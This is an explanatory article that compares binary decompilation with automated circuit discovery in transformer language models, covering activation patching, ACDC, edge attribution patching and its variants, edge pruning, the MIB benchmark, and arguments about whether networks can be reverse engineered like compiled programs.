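# What decades of binary decompilation teach about the limits of automated circuit discovery

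## What a decompiler and a circuit-finding method each try to recover

A decompiler tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program. A circuit-finding method searches a trained neural network for the parts that produce one particular behaviour. Both are forms of reverse engineering. The investigator can run the program or network at will and read every number stored in it, but does not know how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps for reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Programmers have been reverse engineering software since the 1960s, whereas algorithms that pick out circuits in language models date only from the 2020s, so decompilation is a natural place to look for what circuit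 discovery can expect.

### What compilation discards

People write programs in languages such as C, with named variables and functions. A compiler translates that text into instructions for a particular processor and saves them in a file called a binary. Software companies usually strip out the table of names before shipping the binary. The C function below adds up the value of the stock in a warehouse by going through an array of `struct item` records, each of which holds four whole numbers.

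```c
struct item { int id; int quantity; int price; int shelf; };

int stock_value(struct item *items, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += items[i].quantity * items[i].price;
    return total;
}
```

An optimising compiler for 64-bit Intel processors can turn the function into the following instructions. On entry, the register `rdi` holds the array's memory address and `esi` holds the count. The register `eax` accumulates the total.

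```
        test    esi, esi
        jle     empty            ; count is zero or less
        movsxd  rsi, esi
        shl     rsi, 4           ; count times 16 bytes
        add     rsi, rdi         ; address just past the array
        xor     eax, eax         ; total = 0
again:  mov     ecx, [rdi+4]
        imul    ecx, [rdi+8]
        add     eax, ecx
        add     rdi, 16          ; next record
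        cmp     rdi, rsi
        jne     again
        ret
empty:  xor     eax, eax
        ret
```

A decompiler that received only the instructions, without the comments, would print something close to this:

```c
int sub_401130(int *a1, int a2) {
    if (a2 <= 0)
        return 0;
    int *v2 = a1 + 4 * (long)a2;
    int v3 = 0;
    do {
        v3 += a1[1] * a1[2];
        a1 += 4;
    } while (a1 != v2);
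    return v3;
}
```

The decompiled code has lost all the original names, and the function now has a label built from its address. The record structure is also gone, leaving only a stride of 16 bytes and two reads, at 4 and 8 bytes from the start of each record. The `id` and `shelf` fields, which this function never uses, are just unread bytes. The compiler replaced the counter `i` with a pointer that moves along the array until it reaches the end address, which takes less work. The `for` loop has become an initial test followed by a loop that checks its condition at the bottom. The arithmetic is intact, so the two C functions return the same total when given the same array and count.

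A programmer who had declared the stock as rows of four plain integers, without a structure, could have obtained the same instructions. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on neural decompilers, notes that different choices of type can compile to identical code. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021), a programmer defines a point with members `x` and `y`, and the decompiler returns two arrays, so that `p1.x` becomes `v1[0]`. A reader of the output cannot tell that the numbers are coordinates, let alone that they are Cartesian and not polar. *Idioms* (2025) gives the example of a function that fills in a time structure. Its original names make the purpose plain, while the decompiled version performs the same operations with no clue that they concern time. Optimisation can make the code stranger still. In a loop over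 game units from Sourcehold's *Tutorial 3*, the compiled code keeps a pointer to the owner field in the middle of each unit's record and reaches all the other fields by their distance from it.

Compilation also adds code the programmer didn't write. In *Decompilation of Binary Programs*, Cifuentes and Gough (1995) counted 23 procedures in the binary of a C program that prints "hello world", and more than 40 in the binary of the same program written in Pascal. Only `main` is of interest to a reader. Some of the added code is inside the programmer's own functions. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) shows a decompiled program from a hacking competition that still contains the compiler's check against stack overflows, even after a person had restored the program's structures and renamed its variables.

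A compiler preserves only what the rules of the language count as behaviour. If a login program overwrites a password in memory before releasing that memory, an optimiser may delete the overwrite because nothing reads those bytes again. The binary then leaves the password in memory, even though the source code erases it. For this reason, security analysts sometimes read the binary even when they have the source.

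### The stages of a decompiler

The first decompilers were used to move programs from one kind of computer to another. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces them to Maurice Halstead's work on the D-Neliac decompiler in the 1960s. Later tools inherited their architecture from Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 doctoral thesis. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda et al., 2026) credits two releases with bringing decompilation into general use: the commercial Hex-Rays decompiler in 2007, which made C-like pseudocode the standard output, and Ghidra, which became open source in 2019. Pseudocode is appealing because it is easier to read than assembly. In an example from Hex-Rays' *Comparisons of ARM disassembly and decompilation*, a function that sets three fields of a structure to zero is obvious in pseudocode but takes some study in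 assembly.

Cifuentes divided decompilation into seven phases and grouped them into three modules. The front-end depends on the processor, the back-end depends on the output language, and the "universal decompiling machine" between them depends on neither. Her decompiler, dcc, translated DOS programs for the Intel 80286 processor into C.

A decompiler first disassembles the program, decoding its bytes into instructions, and a mistake here carries through to every later stage. In dcc, the parser reads forward from the program's entry point and follows each possible target of every branch it meets. This is difficult because instructions and data look the same in memory. For instance, a `switch` statement often compiles to a jump whose destination comes from a table stored between instructions, and dcc relied on heuristics to recognise such tables.

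Lifting translates the instructions into an intermediate representation, a notation independent of the processor. dcc began with a low-level version close to the assembly and recognised idioms in it, which are short runs of instructions whose joint purpose isn't clear from reading each one alone. On a 16-bit processor, for example, three instructions (`neg dx`, `neg ax`, `sbb dx, 0`) together negate one 32-bit number. Data-flow analysis then turned this low-level version into something like source code, mainly through forward substitution. Where a program puts a value in a register and uses it only once, the tool removes the register and writes the value's expression at the point of use. In an example from Cifuentes and Gough, this reduces seven low-level steps, which use a division and several temporary registers, to one assignment, `si = di % 10`. In the warehouse function, the same process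 turns a load, a multiplication and an addition into one line. Current tools may use several levels of such notation. Binary Ninja has three above the disassembly, as Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez describe in *Does Representation Matter?* (2026).

At this point the program is still a control-flow graph, a diagram of straight runs of instructions joined by jumps. In control-flow structuring, the decompiler searches the graph for patterns that correspond to `if`, `while` and `switch`. For example, two tests that lead to the same place may be the two halves of an "or". If a graph doesn't fit these patterns, a decompiler can make it fit by copying code or adding variables. Cifuentes and Gough rejected this because they thought a decompiler should render the code as it is, so dcc wrote a `goto` instead.

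Type and variable recovery determines which registers and memory locations make up a variable and what kind of value it holds. Cifuentes treated this as part of the other phases, but it has since become its own research area. Decompilers have to rely on indirect evidence, and they still make many errors. In the warehouse function, the instruction `jle` is used for signed comparisons, so the count must be signed. The multiplication produces the same 32 bits whether or not its operands are signed, so it doesn't show whether the prices are signed.

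How a decompiler writes its output is partly a matter of taste. Its back-end can print a loop as `while` or, if it finds a variable that counts the iterations, as `for`. *dewolf* (2022) surveyed users about what they found readable, and its decompiler restores `for` loops more readily than its predecessor did and writes array accesses as `base[i]` instead of address arithmetic.

A stripped binary does not contain the developer's variable names, so a tool has to predict them. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network called DIRTY on nearly a million functions from public C code, and it proposed the developer's original name for a variable 66.4% of the time and the original type 75.8% of the time. It bases these predictions on how other programmers wrote similar code. Research methods differ accordingly. Among the 394 original studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 28 of the 29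 on control-flow structuring use conventional program analysis, while machine learning dominates the work on names. A decompiler's output thus mixes what follows from the binary with what is merely likely, and the two look the same to the reader.

### What analysts do with the result

Malware writers seldom publish their source code, so analysts work from binaries. In *Dr Cristina Cifuentes the mother of decompilation*, an interview with her former university, QUT, Cifuentes mentions working out how a piece of malware operates, along with finding vulnerabilities and deciding how to patch them. An analyst with a suspected Trojan might start at the instruction that sends data over the network and trace the data backwards to learn what the program is stealing. This question is specific enough that the analyst can answer it by reading only a small part of the binary.

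Analysts can read the code without running it (static analysis) or run it and record what happens (dynamic analysis). Static analysis can cover code that almost never runs, but it lacks the actual values, so analysts may not know where a jump leads when the program computes the address as it runs. Dynamic analysis supplies the values, but only for the paths that the chosen inputs take. *Howard* (2011) presents a tool that infers data structures from how a program accesses memory. For example, it records an array when the program accesses memory in a way typical of arrays. It finds nothing in code that never executes. Most serious work combines the two approaches. Abusabha and Hwang describe Revenge, a system that joins a decompiler to a debugger so that analysts can rebuild malware piece by piece while it runs.

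### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that might come next. Nearly all such models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token and its place in the text. Two kinds of component then add to it. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and those before it, and copies information from the heavily weighted ones; this is the only way information gets from one word to another. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the numbers at a single position. If $x_l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, with attention heads $A_{l,h}$ and MLP $M_l$, then in the common arrangement

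$$x_l' = x_l + \sum_h A_{l,h}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l' + M_l(x_l').$$

Components only add to the stream, so the input to each one is the sum of the initial representation and the outputs of all earlier components, apart from a rescaling before each read. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. They can also cut a single edge by removing one component's contribution from the input to one later component and leaving it in place for the rest.

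GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for circuit discovery, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP. Its graph has 158 nodes, including the input and output, and 11,611 edges. Heads and MLPs are convenient parts because the architecture already defines them, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide into these parts, because single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things.

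### What a circuit is

A circuit is a subgraph of this network, a selection of components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. They specify the behaviour with a set of prompts and a score. To test the circuit, they ablate everything outside it, replacing those signals with zero, an average, or values recorded on a different prompt. The circuit is faithful to the extent that $F(C)$, the average score over the prompts with only the circuit $C$ left intact, is close to $F(M)$, the full model's average score. In program analysis, this would be called a dynamic method because the result depends on which prompts the researchers run.

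The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given the prompt "When Anna and Paul went to the station, Paul gave a ticket to", the model favours "Anna" as the next word. The score is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Paul". Wang and colleagues found by hand a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Paul" has occurred twice. Others carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "Paul". The name movers copy a name from earlier in the text to the output, in this case "Anna".

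Described this way, the circuit resembles a three-line program that lists the names, drops the repeated one, and prints the one that remains. But that program is the researchers' interpretation of the heads, which they had to support with separate experiments on what each group attends to and writes. A circuit discovery algorithm automates the choice of subgraph and returns an unlabeled list of heads and edges. Its user must still work out what each part does, much as the reader of `sub_401130` must.

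People want circuits because developers design a network's training process but not the mechanisms it learns. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers need not understand these mechanisms and almost never do. Good behaviour on familiar inputs is weak evidence about them. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only afterwards. Knowing the mechanism might let someone predict what a model will do in untested situations, watch for dangerous reasoning while it runs, or change one behaviour without altering the others.

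Whether automated methods can deliver that kind of knowledge depends on how faithful, complete and scalable they can become. On IOI, a circuit is faithful if the chosen heads alone still give "Anna" a higher probability than the other name, including on sentences outside the test set. A circuit can pass that test and still be incomplete if the search left out spare heads that do the same job. Scale is already a problem in GPT-2 small, whose edges allow $2^{11611}$ possible subgraphs, and the models now in use are far larger. Decompiler writers have faced versions of all three problems, but they can compile a program whose source they know and compare the decompiler's output with that source. Circuit researchers can't make the same comparison, because GPT-2 has no source code for how it identifies indirect objects.

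## How automated circuit discovery works

With no source code to compare against, circuit researchers learn what a part of a network does by interfering with it and watching the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes their standard experiment, activation patching, as three runs of the same model. On IOI, the clean run uses an ordinary prompt, such as the one that ends "Paul gave a ticket to", and the researcher saves every component's output. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt that lacks the clue. For example, changing the second "Paul" to "Maria" removes any reason to prefer Anna to Paul. In the patched run, the model runs on one of the two prompts, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the other run, and all later components compute as usual on the altered signal.

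Suppose the logit of "Anna" exceeds that of "Paul" by 3 in the clean run and by 0 in the corrupted run. If putting one head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference from 3 to 1, the head has an effect of 2. Researchers call this noising, and it tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. Denoising restores a clean value in the corrupted run and tests whether that value alone is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour requires both of two heads, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing. The discovery algorithms below mostly use noising, and they apply it to single edges instead of whole components.

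### What the user decides first

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) breaks the work that people had been doing by hand into three steps. First, a researcher picks a behaviour, prompts that show it and a metric that measures it. Second, the researcher represents the network as a graph. The third step, the only automated one, uses patching to remove the parts of the graph that the behaviour doesn't need. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to do the search, keeps this division of labour.

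The graph can be coarse or fine. The figure of 11,611 edges for GPT-2 small includes each pair of components once. An attention head, however, reads the residual stream in three separate ways. It forms a query at the current position, keys that are compared with the query to determine how much the head attends to each position, and values, which contain the information the head copies. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts these inputs separately, which gives 32,491 edges. The nodes can also be single neurons or, in attribution graphs, learned features.

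The choice of corrupted prompts largely determines what the experiment measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives the example of an IOI prompt in which a random name replaces one of the originals. The experiment then shows how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it produces the right name at all. Good pairs of original and corrupted prompts also take work to write. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) attributes the field's repeated use of the same few tasks to this difficulty.

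The choice of metric affects which circuit an algorithm finds, because the algorithm keeps only the parts of the model that affect the metric. For example, GPT-2 small has "negative" heads that make the correct name less likely. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm missed these heads when they used the logit difference as the metric. When they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have shifted, the algorithm found the negative heads, but only at very strict settings.

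The user also chooses the type of ablation. Many researchers avoid setting activations to zero because this may put a language model into a state that it never reaches on real text. Mueller and colleagues found better circuits with values from a corrupted prompt than with averages. But zeros worked better when Conmy and colleagues ran their algorithm on two tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from known programs. The algorithm recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros and did badly with values from other prompts. Finally, the user sets the size of the circuit, either directly or through a threshold. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance.

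### ACDC tests one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues named their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the whole graph $G$ and works backwards from the output towards the input, as an analyst might trace stolen data back from the instruction that sends it.

```
H = all edges of the graph
for each component v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge from an earlier component w into v:
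        corrupt this edge as well as all edges already removed
        if the output shifts by less than the threshold:
            remove the edge from H for good
return H
```

The shift is the increase in KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. ACDC removes edge $e$ from the current graph $H$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

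A larger threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Since removed edges stay corrupted, whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. In one experiment, the order in which ACDC tested a component's incoming edges changed the result.

The cost is one forward pass over the prompts for every edge, or about 32,000 for GPT-2 small. That is tiny beside the number of possible subgraphs, and ACDC achieves it by never reconsidering an edge. It is still slow, because doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges, and each pass through a larger model also takes longer. (Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the growth as exponential, but the loop tests each edge only once.)

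ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the hand-made circuit. It did worse on other tasks, and Conmy and colleagues warn that its results vary a good deal with the threshold and metric.

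### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the thousands of experiments with a calculation. Syed and colleagues built it on an idea of Neel Nanda's: if a signal changes by a small amount, the metric changes by roughly that amount times the slope. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $h_v$ the input to a later component $v$. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ on the metric $L$ is

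$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_v},$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. One forward pass on each prompt supplies every $z_u$ and $z'_u$. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, supplies the gradient at every component's input. After that, each edge costs only a multiplication of two lists of numbers. The user sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps as many as desired.

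So EAP needs three passes where ACDC needs tens of thousands, and in Syed and colleagues' tests it recovered circuits found by hand better on two tasks out of three. It did so despite inaccurate scores. On a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores matched those of real patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then ACDC on the rest.

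The gradient at a single point can be badly misleading when the metric levels off. Suppose the metric is $\min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, and corruption lowers $x$ from 3 to 0. The metric falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at $x = 3$ is 0, so EAP predicts a change of $-3 \times 0 = 0$ and ranks the edge as useless. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 3 to 0 gives the correct prediction. The gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3 and the predicted change is $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$.

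Hanna and colleagues applied this remedy, known as integrated gradients, to EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, feeds the network a series of blends between the corrupted and clean prompts and averages the gradients:

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial h_v}.$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the lists of numbers that represent the words of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps, usually five. These steps only sample the path. In the example above, they would fall at $x$ = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, where only one of the five gradients is 1, and the prediction would be −0.6. Blending the prompts also moves every signal in the network at once, rather than moving one edge along its own path. A slower variant blends signals inside the network, layer by layer.

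EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its metric, which EAP cannot. EAP takes the gradient on the clean prompt, where the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, zero. The gradient there is also zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was widest on grammar and word meaning. For prompts like "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is", EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were useless until they had about 1,000 edges. On IOI with the logit difference, though, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from actual patching soon passed 80%. EAP-IG did better than EAP mainly because it ranked the few most important edges more accurately. Its estimates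 were not consistently closer to the true effects.

Two later methods attack particular errors in the gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for the curve's bend as well as its slope. For a change $\delta$ in a component's signal, the corrected estimate is

$$\nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

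where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix. In GPT-2 small, a head that helps to detect the repeated name on IOI ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction lifts it to 12th. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the average error for the five most important components fell from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when Zhang and Wang split the change into five smaller ones. Small steps are essential in a case like $\min(x,1)$, where the bend at $x = 3$ is zero as well.

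*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, which changes the backward pass. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the query and key weights are 4 and 5, the score is $(3 \times 4) \times (3 \times 5) = 180$. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it includes the input's effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient at such products. It also flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so that words that could substitute for each other still receive credit.

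### Learned masks and word positions

All these methods score edges one by one and then hope that the best-scoring edges will work together. Edge pruning looks for a set that works together from the start. It gives each edge a number $i_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 and feeds component $v$ a mixture of clean and corrupted signals:

$$h_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right].$$

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $i_{uv}$ while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the $i_{uv}$, which pushes them towards zero. After training, the user rounds each number to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues had already adapted an older mask method to components, and in 2024 Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues published the edge version as Edge Pruning.

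Training a mask takes far more computation than EAP and can run out of memory. Mueller and colleagues managed to run their mask method only on the two smallest of their four models. Starting from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch can shorten the training. Some mask methods need no corrupted prompts, which helps when nobody can write good pairs. Seth and colleagues' software trains one of these, IBCircuit, for 1,000 passes through the data by default.

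Another refinement tracks where in the prompt each edge matters. The usual graph has one node for each head, covering every word in the prompt. But on IOI, the heads that detect the repetition act at the second "Paul", and the name movers act at the last word. A circuit that ignores position has to include these heads at every word. Discovery that ignores position also adds up an edge's effects over all the words, so a positive effect at one word can cancel a negative effect at another. Position-aware discovery gives each component a separate node for each position. This makes the graph much larger, and the prompts need matching layouts, since the seventh word may play different roles in different sentences. But the method gives a better trade-off between faithfulness and the number of edges, according to *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which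 uses position-aware EAP to study how models of up to 12 billion parameters grade text.

### Which methods lead

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark scores a circuit $C$ by

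$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge corrupted. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

MIB then plots $f$ against circuit size and reports two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is suited to studying how the model performs the task, including its mistakes.

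The table gives averages over eleven combinations of model and task. The CPR figures come from Edin and colleagues, and the CMD averages are derived from Mueller and colleagues' results.

| Method | Computation | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | none | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| EAP | two forward passes, one backward | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending signals inside the network | five steps for each layer | 1.30 | 0.09 |
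| EAP-IG, blending prompts | five steps | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | as EAP, with an altered backward pass | 2.13 | about level with EAP-IG |

GIM clearly leads on CPR, but the gradient methods are nearly tied on CMD, where plain EAP is about as good as its successors. Mueller and colleagues also patched every edge directly where that was feasible, but this was not always the best method. Its CPR on IOI was 2.30 in GPT-2 small but only 1.21 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG reached 1.63. Direct patching is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts for it, and like the gradient methods, it tests each edge separately.

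Both measures also give little weight to the small circuits that people might hope to read. Because each measure is an area, circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the total, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for about 1% of it.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the benchmark's organisers ran in 2025. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of edge pruning and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Another team kept EAP-IG's scores and improved the selection of edges, mainly by discarding those that helped on some samples of the prompts and hurt on others. Its circuits did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depended on the measure.

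The newest comparison, in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), has the same result. The paper tests its own method, JuntaLearner, against Matryoshka Attribution, also from 2026. On MIB, Matryoshka Attribution scores better on CPR, and JuntaLearner scores better on CMD. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR comes from the part of the curve above 1, where a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain.

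Most users have stayed with the methods that need less compute. Seth and colleagues' software offers thirteen algorithms and recommends EAP-IG by default, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses EAP-IG with the original five steps to study models' errors. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) used circuits to choose which parts of a model to retrain, and got markedly better results with EAP than with ACDC or Edge Pruning. ACDC is still used on small models. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it 75 times on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

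## How far neural networks resemble compiled programs

A discovery algorithm is only useful if a person can understand the parts it keeps. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect that people can in an informal essay from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah compared a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a compiled binary, and matched the other parts of a computer to parts of a network in the same way. The last two columns of the table apply these comparisons to the earlier examples.

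| Compiled program | Neural network | Warehouse function | GPT-2 small on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | 15 instructions | about 124 million numbers |
| Processor | Architecture | 64-bit Intel processor | twelve layers of heads and MLPs |
| Memory | Activations | registers and the stock array | residual stream and component outputs |
| Variable | Neuron or feature | the running total in `eax` | a signal that "Paul" has occurred twice |

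A parameter resembles an instruction because it determines how earlier activations affect later ones. A reader learns little from the statement `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, and the same is true of a weight between two neurons. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah gave the example of a car-detecting neuron in an image classifier. Its incoming weights look arbitrary until one learns that some come from a window detector and others from a wheel detector. It is then clear that the neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

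Most circuit discovery doesn't read the parameters directly. Patching a running model, as ACDC does, is closer to using a debugger than a decompiler. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) makes a similar distinction between existing methods, which need activations or other internal states, and working from the weights alone, which is more like reading a program.

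### The argument from finite code

Olah also used the comparison to argue that people can understand networks. The argument has four premises:

1. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them.
2. So does a program, but its code describes its behaviour on all of them in a manageable space.
3. People have come to understand even very large binaries, such as operating systems.
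4. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour.

Olah concluded that people may be able to understand the parameters too, though it would be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

The first premise is well supported. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token prompts. Considering only realistic inputs still leaves too many to examine. Olah gives the example of a photograph, where any object might enter the frame from any side.

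The second and fourth premises are true, but finiteness doesn't establish much, since a table of GPT-2's answers to all those prompts would also be finite. Code is useful because it has regularities. For example, the same 15 instructions handle three warehouse items or three million. The argument therefore holds only if networks have regularities that a person could find.

Some small neural networks resemble compiled programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small GPT-2-style models into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's rescaling steps, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The translations of two models that find the most frequent character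 in a string had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then used a learned mask, much as in edge pruning, to remove the parts that had little effect on the output. This shrank both programs to three lines, which count the characters and give the highest score to the most common one.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the model on at least 90% of test inputs. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages for which they had a model that could handle longer inputs than it was trained on. It failed on the six tasks and languages where no model could do this. So the method mostly found readable programs in networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

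Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a terabyte of parameters has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model much smaller. This is a good argument against expecting a one-paragraph explanation, but Olah never promised one, and nobody can explain an operating system in a paragraph either. It is harder to answer their other objection, that a compressed explanation loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues' method has this weakness because it uses only sampled inputs to determine what to remove.

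The third premise is true mainly of parts of binaries. According to Neel Nanda's notes on a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysts rarely try to decompile a whole program. Olah admitted in the talk that he knew little about reverse engineering ordinary software, and guessed that any interesting network would be harder than the Linux kernel. Experience with software therefore gives more reason to hope for answers to particular questions about a network than for a complete explanation of it. Two leading teams have changed their aims accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move away from ambitious reverse engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding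 the mechanisms of models to work that could help safety within 18 months.

### What makes networks harder

An analyst looking at `sub_401130` can assume that somebody wrote it for a purpose and ask how a programmer would have approached the task. A network has no such author, since people specify only how it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes. Training can be compared to compiling, with the data as source code, except that the data need not contain the method the network learns. The small transformer mentioned earlier used Fourier transforms to compute clock-face sums, although a list of correct sums doesn't include that method. Researchers who reverse engineer a network thus have to devise the description themselves. The exceptions are artificial, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles.

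Hardware also helps the software analyst find variables. In the warehouse function, the instructions read four bytes at a time, so the analyst can be fairly sure those four bytes hold one number, even without knowing that it is a price. A network's activations are long lists of numbers, and a property such as "this name is a repeat" may be spread over many of them. Olah thought networks had a partial equivalent of bytes. The activation function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes each neuron more likely to have one meaning. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Nanda's notes describe the difficulty of finding representations as a big difference from software, where inputs usually come in standard formats.

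This difference may be smaller than it seemed in 2022. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, on its architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

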